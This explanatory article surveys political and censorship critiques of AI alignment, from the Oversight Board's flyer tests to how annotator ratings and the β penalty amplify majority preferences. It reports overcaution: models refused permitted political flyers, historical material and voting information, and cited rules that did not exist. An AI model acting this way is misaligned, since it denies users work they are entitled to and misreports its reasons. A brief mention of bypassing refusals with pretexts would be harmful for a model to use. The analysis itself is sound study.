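# Censorship and political critiques of AI safety and alignment work

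## What the critics object to, and the two meanings of "AI safety"

Companies that build AI chatbots decide which requests their systems answer or decline, and in what tone. They call much of this work AI safety, or alignment, which means trying to make an AI system behave as somebody intends. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, conservatives, civil libertarians, writers on the left and some AI researchers have objected to this work. Their complaints differ, but most amount to the claim that a few firms, and the governments able to pressure them, are building their own preferences into tools that millions of people use to find information and to write. Many of these critics call this censorship. Some alignment researchers reply that the critics have confused two separate jobs that share a name.

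The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, gives an example of the behaviour in dispute. The Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial AI models to write protest flyers criticising national leaders, making each request five times per model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the flyers against President Donald Trump and King Charles III every time. It refused every request for a flyer against President Xi Jinping of China, and wrote in one reply that it could not critique Xi "or any other political leader". The requests went from an Australian internet address to servers mostly in the United States, so Chinese law applied to neither the user nor the servers.

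The refusals raise the question of who decided that this user could have one flyer and not the other, and by what right. The Board could not say who decided. It thought the pattern might come from biases in the training text, side effects of alignment training, deliberate restriction or some mixture of these. The model's own explanation is unreliable, because models produce plausible reasons that need not match the cause, and as far as the Board could tell, the general rules that models cited did not exist. The technology does not force companies to build models that refuse, since Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast turned down none of the Board's requests for critical flyers and poems. Claude Sonnet 4 turned down 59% of the requests about countries that punish criticism of their rulers and 16% of those about countries that do not. The Associated Press asked several AI companies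 about the results and got no immediate reply, Tang (2026) reported in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

As for the right, a company may ordinarily decide what its own product will do. But a model like this one also runs inside other firms' products, so a refusal that it learned in one place can turn up in a great many others, and the user gets no notice of where it came from. (The Board tested the models through the interface that software developers use. Anthropic's consumer app may behave differently.)

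### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue or answer text. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes how the company makes one. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word, such as the word most likely to follow "instead of turning left, she turned". From billions of sentences it learns grammar, many facts, some ability to reason and some of the biases in those sentences. The resulting base model will continue a text, but the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it may not follow instructions, because it has not been trained to.

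Post-training supplies that. OpenAI says that human reviewers rated sample answers according to written guidelines, and that it trained the model on the ratings. Some guidelines were specific ("do not complete requests for illegal content") and some were loose ("avoid taking a position on controversial topics"). OpenAI could not write a rule for every question, so it relied on the model to generalise from the examples. Refusals, in which the model declines all or part of a request, often come from this training, although companies can also add instructions and filters around the finished model.

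Because the model generalises, it may be unclear who decided how it would respond to a given request. In early 2023 ChatGPT declined to write a poem admiring Trump, saying it had no "personal opinions or political bias", and then wrote one admiring Joe Biden. Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* printed both replies. A tweet about a similar pair of requests drew 29 million views. According to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*, researchers at OpenAI had already noticed "refusals" of requests that the model should have answered, and could not explain them. Researchers at Brookings reproduced the uneven result in mid-April but found in early May that it no longer occurred. If Semafor's sources were right, nobody chose this outcome, although OpenAI had chosen the guidelines and the reviewers.

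Alignment is the usual name for the goal of post-training, but its definitions differ on whose intentions or values a model should follow, which matters to the critics. Christiano (2022), in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, defines it as the technical problem of building systems that try to do "what their designer wants them to do". *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) also uses the developer's intention as the standard. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, quote a broader definition, under which AI systems should behave "in line with human intentions and values". A model that recites a ruler's propaganda as its designer intended is well aligned by the designer's standard but probably not by the standard of human values, which also requires deciding which humans count. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that when people speak of AI that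 does what "we" want, "we" currently means private companies.

### One word for two jobs

"AI safety" can mean preventing catastrophe, by keeping advanced systems under human control and stopping people from using them to cause mass harm. It can also mean limiting everyday answers that are offensive, misleading or risky. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, from June 2024, describes how the meaning shifted from the first to the second. The phrase came into use about a decade earlier among researchers who feared that an advanced AI would pursue its own agenda and destroy civilisation. Ethics specialists then raised the alarm about biased software in lending, hiring and policing. After ChatGPT, companies with products trained on most of the internet added "guardrails" to reduce the falsehoods and hate speech those products generated, and people called that safety too.

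OpenAI's own statements combine the two meanings. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) cites the company's 2018 Charter, which expressed concern about a race to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work) "without time for adequate safety precautions". The same post describes classifiers, separate programs that label text, which OpenAI built to detect erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) covers, on a single web page, the aim of keeping powerful AI safe, a ban on "hateful, harassing, violent or adult content", privacy, factual accuracy, and the need for more caution as models grow more capable. It also reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, but does not break that figure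 down, so a reader cannot tell how much of the improvement concerned dangerous requests and how much concerned sexual content.

This is more than branding. OpenAI wrote in a 2022 post that it developed InstructGPT, a set of models fine-tuned to follow users' intentions, to make progress on long-term alignment problems and not for commercial reasons. Customers strongly preferred those models to the base version, partly because they stayed on task and partly because they produced less output that was harmful or wrong. A method for getting a model to do what its makers want works about equally well whatever they want, so the research on preventing catastrophe and the product work on making models polite ended up using the same tools.

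Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, Christiano worried that companies would use alignment to train "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", and that people annoyed by those systems would turn against alignment itself. He put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe from AI at around 10–20% and wanted to stop developers from deploying systems with a significant risk of killing everyone. As a researcher, he took no side on whether a model should produce sexual content or comment on politics. Casper, in a reply, shared the worry about backlash but rejected the idea that work on existential risk is entirely separate from work on present systems. The two overlap in places. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to make a biological weapon is both restricting content and guarding against mass death.

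A commenter under Christiano's post objected that even if AI companies competed on price, they might all train their models in the same ideology, and so hold more cultural power than universities or the press ever have. Christiano thought that such a company would make itself an obvious political target. He added that people who dislike how AI empowers their opponents should resist AI development directly rather than rely on nobody being able to control it. This answer separates alignment from its uses, as he wanted, but does little for people who want AI without the ideology.

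### Four families of critics

The well-known venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already expressed the confusion Christiano feared. On 3 December 2022, Andreessen tweeted that AI regulation, AI ethics, AI safety and AI censorship were all the same thing (Global Nerdy's *Marc Andreessen’s bad AI take*, a hostile blog post, preserves the tweet). Fortune (2023) reported that the following June he compared AI guardrails to content moderation on social media, where he thought governments and activists had imposed their opinions on platforms, but gave no specific example of AI censorship. In December 2024, according to UnHerd (2024), he called AI a "censorship machine" and said that this was "100% intentional".

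The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* sets out the conservative case at more length. It criticizes Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI citing safety and then wrote a "constitution", a list of principles for training models to be helpful, harmless and honest. The essay asks "Harmless to whom?" It argues that nobody voted on the constitution and that the people who drafted it belong to a progressive monoculture, so "safety" now serves the purpose that "misinformation" served during the pandemic. It also argues that the two meanings of "AI safety" appear together because demands to halt AI altogether make control over what AI may say look moderate. For evidence, it mostly invites readers to try prompts about climate, voter ID or gender, and it reports no systematic test. Researchers can test whether the drafters' politics shape a model's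 answers, but the claim about motive needs more evidence, and OpenAI's bafflement over the Trump poem is evidence against the view that every lopsided refusal is deliberate.

Civil libertarians care less about which side loses. An essay in Time in early 2024 accepted that chatbots should not hand out plans for chemical or biological weapons or help to make child sexual abuse material, but objected that ChatGPT and Gemini enforced far wider and vaguer ideas of "harm" and that users could not see what the rules were or the reasons for them. Its example was Lenny Bruce, the comedian whom American courts convicted of obscenity in the 1960s and whom New York pardoned after his death. Both chatbots called him groundbreaking but refused to give examples of the material that made him so. ChatGPT said it would share information only in ways "respectful and appropriate for all users". Bruce's routines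 are full of slurs, which helps explain the refusals, but the request was for the historical record of a censorship case. The essay conceded that anyone could still find the routines through a search engine. It warned about what would happen once the same models were built into search, email and word processors, and about regulators whose attention to harms would give companies reason to keep their definitions broad. An article on the site of FIRE, an American free-speech group, calls the underlying attitude "Preemptive Safetyism", the wish to block speech before anyone has made it.

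The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) reports that the organisation had found overbroad and vague rules at six leading developers in February 2024, but that some models had become more open by April 2025.

Critics on the left object to concentrated power. In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, Wang and Göksel call "alignment" branding that hides the power of the companies and the states behind them. Peter and Devlin (2025) argue more mildly in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that current methods mostly reflect the preferences of a narrow reference group and impose them on everyone else. They conclude that decisions about a model's values should move closer to the people and settings it serves.

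Ball and Hackemann, who work in alignment themselves, make the anti-authoritarian critique. They argue that the field's methods will serve any ruler or company that gets to set the values.

These critics all distrust reassuring words. The Dossier asks who could be against safety, Wang and Göksel complain that "alignment" is an uncritically positive term, and Ball and Hackemann say that their own colleagues have stopped questioning it. The critics would agree on very little else in politics, so the overlap is worth taking seriously. All four families also object that a small number of developers set limits that users cannot inspect.

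The critics disagree about who is silencing whom. The Dossier says progressives in Silicon Valley are silencing conservatives. Wang and Göksel, writing early in Trump's second term, expected his administration to push models into withholding help with abortion or advice about gay and transgender children. Both could be right about different years, since either side could use the same means of controlling models. The critics also disagree about motive. Andreessen sees intent, the Time essay grants that Google's diversity rules for Gemini were probably well meant, and Ball and Hackemann describe a tool that its makers are building by accident.

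The critics' remedies conflict more seriously. The Dossier wants legislators to "use leverage" on the safety movement, and some Republicans have tried. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes how Representative Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 technology companies in March 2025 over alleged pressure from the Biden administration to censor AI. Civil libertarians object to politicians of any party having leverage over a chatbot's opinions. The Dossier also dismisses the debate over existential risk as a distraction, as do Wang and Göksel, but Ball and Hackemann hold that alignment research is necessary to prevent serious harm and should continue.

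### Two definitions of censorship

Part of the dispute is over what "censorship" means. Ball and Hackemann use a narrow definition from the Cambridge Dictionary, which applies the word only when an authority restricts which ideas people may voice and keeps communications from the public because of the ideas they contain. Wang and Göksel define it more widely, as "any intentional suppression of certain content from an information system by states and corporations". Their definition explicitly includes companies and doesn't require an objection to ideas, but the suppression must still be intentional.

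| Case | Narrow definition | Wide definition |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator orders companies to make their models refuse criticism of the ruling party | Censorship | Censorship |
| A company trains its model to refuse bomb-making instructions | Probably not, since the objection is to a capability and not to an idea | Censorship |
| A company trains its model to withhold one side of a political dispute | Censorship, if a private company counts as an authority | Censorship |
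| A model refuses a request because of patterns in its training text that nobody at the company chose | Not by the company | Not by the company |

The wide definition covers many things that almost nobody objects to. Wang and Göksel accept this, writing that censorship "isn't always inherently objectionable". Calling something censorship in their sense therefore doesn't imply that it is wrong. But in ordinary speech the word is an accusation, so it is easy to show that something meets the wide definition and then treat that as proof of the narrower, accusatory claim.

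The flyer about Xi is hard to place under either heading. If Anthropic trained its model to protect certain leaders, the refusal is censorship in the wide sense and arguably in the narrow one. If the model learned its caution from text that repressive governments had shaped, Anthropic suppressed nothing on purpose, and any censorship was by governments whose laws did not apply to the user. The Oversight Board calls the result "censorship-by-proxy", whether or not anyone intended it.

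## How a definition of harm becomes a model's behaviour

Few people would object to a company's rule that its chatbot should not produce election misinformation, but somebody still has to decide whether a claim about postal ballots is false, disputed or merely unwelcome. The company can apply the rule in at least six places, and a different person or program interprets it in each.

Ball and Hackemann sort these places into three groups: filtering the text that a model learns from, post-training, and controls that operate while people use the finished model. Earlier controls affect the model more deeply and cost more to change. The table divides these groups more finely.

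| Stage | Who writes the rule | Who or what interprets it | What an outsider can see | How quickly the company can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training text | The developer | Word lists, lists of blocked sites, classifiers | Usually a vague description | Slowly, by training a new model from scratch |
| Instructions to annotators | The developer | Each annotator | Very little, apart from leaks | The text at once, the model only after new ratings and more training |
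| Reward model | Nobody; a program learns it from the ratings | The reward model | Almost nothing, for commercial models | After new ratings and more training |
| Written principles | The developer | A language model | The document, if the company publishes it | Faster than with human ratings, but still with more training |
| System prompt | The developer, or a firm building on the model | The finished model | Sometimes the text, which users can often extract | At once |
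| Classifier | The developer | The classifier | A blocked answer, seldom the reason | Quickly for a keyword list, more slowly for a trained classifier |

### Filtering the training text

A company can remove text before the model learns from it. Simple filters count words from a list or block whole websites. More elaborate ones use a classifier, which can detect abstract features such as viewpoint. A word list would be nearly useless for the election rule, because a news report that debunks a false claim about voting machines uses the same words as the claim. A classifier would do better, but somebody would have to train it on examples, which would become the working definition of misinformation.

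Filtering the training text has the deepest effect of any stage. If a fact never appears in that text, the model cannot supply it unless somebody adds it later in training or in the conversation. Reversing the decision means training again from scratch, so filtering is a poor way to handle a dispute that arises in the middle of a campaign.

Outsiders rarely learn what a company removed. Wang and Göksel complain that even developers of "open" models describe their filters in phrases like "according to a variety of Meta safety standards". The Olmo models are an exception because their developers publish the training data and copies of the model from each stage of training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) sampled 144,927 documents from the example conversations that taught Olmo 3 to act as an assistant. It classified 2.27% of them as left-leaning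 and 0.36% as right-leaning, a ratio of about six to one. More than 97% fell into neither group, and the count doesn't show whether anyone chose the ratio.

### What companies tell annotators

In post-training, the developer shows people, usually called annotators or labellers, several answers to the same request and asks which is best. Most of what outsiders know about these annotators comes from papers published in 2022 and 2023. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found that companies disclosed less as their products matured.

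OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT is among the most detailed about the people who judged the model's answers. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI. Some 53% were in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and about 90% had a degree. OpenAI chose them partly for how closely they agreed with its own researchers about which content was sensitive and which answers were better, so their judgements would tend to match the researchers' opinions. The researchers acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group and not to "human values" in general.

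OpenAI told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when they rated answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness when they rated answers for the final evaluation. A labeller could reasonably have scored the same doubtful answer about ballots differently in the two tasks.

Anthropic took a looser approach in its 2022 work, mostly letting its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit" and not selecting them for agreement with its staff. The workers were all in the United States, 68% were White, and more than 70% had a degree. To gather data on harm, Anthropic asked them to provoke the model and then pick the more harmful of two replies. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 without saying how many people made them or who they were. OpenAI published no further details about its labellers for GPT-4 or later models, and Chalkidis found none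 for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

When instructions are loose, annotators have to make policy themselves. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares them to judges, who must also weigh conflicting principles. For example, if a user feels tired and cannot concentrate, annotators will choose different replies depending on whether they care most about accuracy, getting the user to see a doctor, or calming the user, and each can defend the choice. But judges give reasons and a higher court can overturn their rulings, whereas annotators only click on an answer. In two public sets of safety ratings, Buyl and colleagues found that annotators had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily.

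A leak in 2025 gave outsiders a rare look at current instructions. Politico obtained two versions of the guidelines for contractors in Barcelona who rate answers from Apple's AI system, one from 2024 and one from after President Trump's return to office. According to MobileSyrup (2025), the newer version required more care over diversity programmes, vaccines and elections. AppleInsider put the number of contractors at around 200 and dated the update to March 2025. Apple rejected Politico's account, as 9to5Mac reports in *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, and so did Transperfect, the firm that employs the contractors. AppleInsider noted that the two companies denied a change of "policy" but did not deny updating the guidelines regularly. The timing could point to political influence, but any company would have reason to revise such a document after an election year and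 a change of government.

Even a leaked guideline would not show how the model behaves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that because companies keep this work private, outsiders cannot check whether a model's behaviour matches what the company told its annotators.

### How 70% becomes 98.6%

The next step converts the ratings into a score, which can turn a majority preference into a nearly unanimous one. For example, a user might ask whether voting by post is less secure than voting in person. Answer A gives no judgement and refers the user to the local election office, while answer B sets out the evidence on both sides. The annotators can see the election rule, and 70% of them prefer A.

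The usual method assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of people preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

This is the logistic function, which gives 50% for a gap of zero and approaches 100% as the gap grows. Conversely, a 70% preference means a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The reward model is a program that learns to predict these scores, including for answers that no annotator has seen.

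The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, and adds a penalty for drifting away from the model it started with. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the ideal result: the trained model's probability for each answer is proportional to the starting probability times exp(score/β). With only two answers, that becomes

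new odds of A against B = starting odds × exp(gap/β)

If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer and β is 1, the new odds are 7 to 3, so the model gives answer A 70% of the time, matching the annotators. If β is 0.2, the exponent is five times as large and the odds rise to about 69 to 1, so the model gives answer A about 98.6% of the time.

A β of 0.2 is mild by the standards of the field. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1. The same formula gives these results from an even start:

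| Share of annotators who prefer A | Output of A with β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 98.6% | 99.98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

A model can give nearly uniform answers without anyone wanting it to. Seven in ten annotators thought A was somewhat better, and the engineer who set β was probably trying to get good prose. Yet with β at 0.2, a user would see answer B about once in 70 attempts. If the same three in ten annotators are in the minority on every question about elections, the model would almost never give the answers they prefer, although a model that matched the ratings would give those answers 30% of the time. Under Wang and Göksel's definition of censorship, which requires intent, it is hard to say that anyone has censored answer B.

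The developer cannot simply set β to 1, because a high value keeps the chatbot close to the original model, which is worse at giving people what they want (*Diverse Preference Optimization*, 2025). Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model near its starting point and one that rewards variety. In theory, a developer could then tune the second part until the answers matched the spread of opinion. In their test on a small open model, quality fell as variety rose, so the best results came from a setting between the usual method and full proportionality.

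They also concede that amplifying a majority is sometimes right. In the Anthropic data they used, raters disagree about 37% of the time, and other researchers think much of that is random error. If 70% of annotators correctly identify the date of an election, a chatbot shouldn't give the wrong date to 30% of users. The formula can't distinguish that case from a political disagreement because its input is 70% in both.

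Researchers disagree about the technical cause. Slocum and colleagues blame the form of the penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the goal of maximising the average score and argues that the penalty only holds this pressure back. The two accounts are closer than they sound, since without any penalty the ideal model would always give the top-scoring answer, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with the penalty, every answer the starting model could write keeps a probability above zero, but a probability of one in a million would be little help to someone looking for the minority view.

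### What the formula leaves out

The example assumed an even start for simplicity. If the starting model wrote answer A only 10% of the time, the same gap with β at 0.2 would raise that to about 88%. An answer with zero probability in the starting model stays at zero whatever the annotators prefer, so decisions about the training text still matter.

Real models also choose among a vast number of possible answers, and the reward model has to score most of them by analogy with the answers annotators rated. It may have learned that annotators liked caution about postal ballots, or only that they liked a certain polite tone. In the first case, the caution might spread to questions about school boards and trade unions that no annotator considered.

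Training may not reach the ideal result either. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines models that cannot represent the ideal mixture of answers. A small β tends to push such a model towards a narrow set of answers that score well. Its actual output may therefore be more uniform than the formula predicts, or less uniform if the developer stops training early.

The most basic assumption is that annotators have preferences to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding any opinion, or made one up on the spot. They found that the inconsistencies in two sets of ratings were skewed in particular directions, so they would not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In those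 cases, a different quality check might change the 70% in the formula to 45%.

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the annotators' choices without a separate reward model. Slocum and colleagues show that the same formula applies to DPO.

### When the annotators change

If the method magnifies majorities, it matters a good deal who gives the ratings. The Olmo models let researchers check first whether the ratings are the source of a model's caution. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested Olmo 3.1 Instruct, a chat model, after each stage of training. The model's tendency to favour harmless options barely changed when it learned from example conversations, then jumped at the DPO stage. A sister model trained in the same stages showed no such jump. At the DPO stage, the developers had trained the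 chat model on comparisons between an assistant's replies, and the sister model on comparisons between strong and weak reasoning. The jump therefore seems to come from what the comparisons rank, not from DPO itself.

Other biases are present before post-training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured a bias rate of 17.8% in a smaller Olmo model at that point. Training on example conversations roughly doubled the rate, and each later stage raised it further. Critics who blame annotators for a model's refusals may well be right, but they have a weaker case for blaming annotators for every bias in its answers.

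The best direct evidence on the make-up of annotators comes from an experiment in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's replies to prompts about gender. Raters of the same reply disagreed in about 85% of cases. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized models on the ratings of one group at a time, using equal amounts of data from each group.

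The choice of raters had a modest effect on the models' behaviour. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 points. An effect on one quality did not extend to the other.

How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. When they kept every rating, including those that contradicted each other, toxicity fell by 0.242 on their scale. It fell by 0.158 when they used the majority's verdict, and by only 0.039 when they kept just the replies on which everyone agreed. Averaging the ratings lowered toxicity by 0.229, even though it leaves only one label per reply, as the majority's verdict does. This suggests that keeping every rating didn't work better simply because it left more data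 to train on.

Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, scored the outputs, so the results depend partly on its standard for toxicity. Conservatives were under-represented, and people within each group often disagreed, so "the conservative model" is a loose description. Treating lower toxicity as success also favours some groups' judgments over others', because the groups disagreed about what counted as toxic. Still, the results make it hard to believe that a company would get the same product whichever annotators it hired.

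Companies increasingly use models instead of people as raters, but this does not remove the problem. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' content moderation judgements with those of ten demographic groups. On three of its four datasets, models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. On the fourth, the pattern varied between models.

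*BA-DPO* (2026) offers developers a method for correcting annotators' biases. It can detect that one annotator leans further than another, but it cannot detect a lean that all of them share from their comparisons. Somebody has to specify beforehand which features of an answer count as bias and which as quality. If conservative critics are right that everyone involved leans progressive, the ratings will not reveal it.

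### Training from written principles

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022, partly to replace these scattered judgements with a list of principles that the company writes and people can read. In the first phase, the model answers a request, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it, and Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten version. In the second phase, a model compares two answers against a principle, and its choices replace the annotators' choices. The rest of the training is much as before, with a reward model and a penalty.

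In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, developers teach the model the company's written policies and train it to reason about them before it replies. If a user asks about postal ballots, the model might work through the policy on elections and then decide how much to say. Neither method needs human ratings to teach the model what is harmful. Ball and Hackemann observe that this also makes the rules easier to change, since a company can edit a document and retrain the model without hiring anyone to make new comparisons.

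People can learn more from reading the principles than from 160,000 anonymous clicks. But the model now interprets the principles, and they can conflict as easily as they did for human annotators. "Do not spread misinformation" and "present several perspectives" will sometimes require different answers about the same ballot. Anthropic's original method settled such conflicts partly by chance. Buyl and colleagues quote the company's explanation that the model draws one principle at a time and "does not look at every principle every time".

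In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how far a written rule determines a model's answer. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two respectable values and put them to twelve leading models of the time. The models' answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of these requests. The researchers then gave three AI judges OpenAI's full Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, and asked whether particular answers complied with it. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time. Agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

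Much of that disagreement came from different readings of the document's wording, and some requests also exposed contradictions in it. All five OpenAI models broke the rules in 9.7% of the cases where they differed most from one another, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they differed least. Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult, so ordinary questions would presumably produce more agreement, but contested political questions are likely to resemble the difficult ones.

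Rules that enter a model through training can also outlast the document that contained them. Meta reported that models had generated most of Llama 3's post-training data, and Wang and Göksel warn that a new model will inherit the restrictions of the older model that generated its training examples. A company could delete its election policy and still find traces of it in its models two generations later.

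### Rules added after training

The system prompt is the instructions that the developer places before the user's message, often where the user can't see them. It is very easy to change, and xAI has used it to alter the politics of its chatbot Grok. According to Wang and Göksel, OpenAI used the system prompt in the months before the 2024 American election to make ChatGPT refuse to answer general questions about how to vote in the United States, including how to register, vote by post and find a polling place.

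An instruction that broad blocks accurate information about polling places along with misinformation. It may have been a sensible precaution, since models invent facts and a wrong address could keep someone from voting. But somebody at OpenAI could write it in an afternoon, without annotators or a training run, and the public knows about it because system prompts are easy to extract.

The last stage is a classifier, which checks the request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. Some classifiers only look for phrases such as "how to build a bomb", while others are trained models. A classifier for election misinformation would have trouble with a teacher's request for three false claims about voting machines for a lesson on spotting them, because it looks much like a request from someone who wants to spread the claims. When a classifier blocks something, the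 user usually doesn't learn why.

To an outsider, a refusal about elections could have come from any of these stages, although the circumstances sometimes narrow the possibilities. The Oversight Board requested protest flyers through the developer interface, where the consumer app's system prompt would not normally apply. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote an explanation when it refused to criticise Xi Jinping, whereas a classifier would more likely have cut the answer off. Both facts suggest that the refusals were learned in training, which is the hardest stage for outsiders to examine.

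## Is all alignment censorship? The argument and the replies

A developer that filters text, ranks answers, writes principles and installs classifiers controls what its model produces at every stage. Wang and Göksel conclude that "All AI alignment is censorship". Wang researches digital surveillance and online censorship, Göksel used to build language technology at Microsoft, and their essay treats chatbots as the next stage of the long fight over internet controls. In their view, most discussion of AI risk focuses on the danger that models or their users will become too powerful, and neglects the companies and states that control the models. They attribute this partly to AI companies, governments and technology billionaires funding so much of the research.

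### The argument in four steps

Their essay doesn't number its premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Alignment changes which outputs are likely, making some more probable and others less.
2. Deciding what to suppress is a political act.
3. The companies that make models, and the states that can press on those companies, hold the power to decide.
4. Therefore alignment is censorship.

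The claim about probabilities is true. In the example about postal ballots, training on a 70% preference cut answer B to about one reply in 70. Any training does something similar, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so making one answer more likely makes the rest less likely. Suppose a base model answers "Sydney" three times in ten when asked for the capital of Australia. Training it to answer "Canberra" suppresses "Sydney", and training it to be polite likewise suppresses insults.

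The Canberra correction is harder to see as a political act. Wang and Göksel have a stronger argument about abortion or immigration, where what some people call "anti-disinformation" others call "silencing dissent". Accuracy can become political too. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a company that removes only falsehoods might still remove more from one side. But a great deal of alignment concerns arithmetic, formatting and following instructions, and calling all of that political leaves the word with very little meaning.

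Wang and Göksel have decent evidence that companies and states hold the power. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few developers can afford it, and governments can pressure them with laws, fines and other sanctions. They also mention that OpenAI put a former director of the National Security Agency on its board in 2024, although a board seat is better evidence of access than of control. Users still have some power, since when the essay appeared in early 2025, they could often find out how to break into a house by claiming to be the landlord.

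Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Publishers of school history books also decide what to leave out, and those decisions are often political, but few people would call every omission censorship. Wang and Göksel reach their conclusion by defining censorship to include any intentional suppression of content by a state or corporation. Under that definition, the argument doesn't need the claim about politics, which only explains why the conclusion matters.

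The definition covers training for accuracy and for politeness. Oddly, it excludes a hobbyist who trains the same refusals into a downloaded model, because a hobbyist is neither a state nor a corporation. Under the narrower dictionary definition, which requires an authority to be restricting ideas, correcting "Sydney" and discouraging insults are not censorship, but hiding one side of a political dispute may well be. The claim that some alignment is censorship can therefore be defended under either definition, but the claim that all of it is requires the wider one.

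Wang and Göksel would probably accept that. They want "alignment" to lose its positive connotation, and they ask readers to imagine social media companies describing content moderation as alignment with universal human values. Their point about rhetoric is fair, but if "censorship" covers both correcting a model's mistake about a capital city and hiding a massacre, the word doesn't help anyone decide which to oppose.

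Other researchers distinguish censorship from other moderation by the reasons for suppressing content. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara note that censorship is often treated as one kind of moderation. They ask whether the missing content is harmful or whether leaving it out serves an institution's interests. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) likewise traces refusals to companies' management of their own risks and to decisions that outsiders cannot see.

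### A toolkit that works for anyone

Ball and Hackemann make a more modest claim that is harder to dismiss. They argue that alignment methods are "purpose-agnostic" and would work just as well for a censor, not that alignment is itself censorship. They compare alignment to nuclear physics, which led to both power stations and bombs. In their summary of the paper, they explain that they are worried about a person deliberately misusing the methods, whereas most alignment researchers worry about an AI system that pursues the wrong goals.

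The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main conferences in the field, named the paper its outstanding position paper of 2026 (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*). The chairs who chose it wrote that it challenged a "comfortable assumption held by some of us that we are a force for good", and praised its evidence and its attention to opposing views.

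Ball and Hackemann compare what a would-be censor needs at each stage. (A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds.)

| | Filtering of training text | Post-training | Controls at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pre-training process | The model's weights | The running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
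| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of effect | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

These are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that a censor must choose between cheap controls that leave the model's knowledge untouched and deep ones that only a government or very large firm can afford. Post-training falls in between, and other people can sometimes undo its effects with further training or find ways around them.

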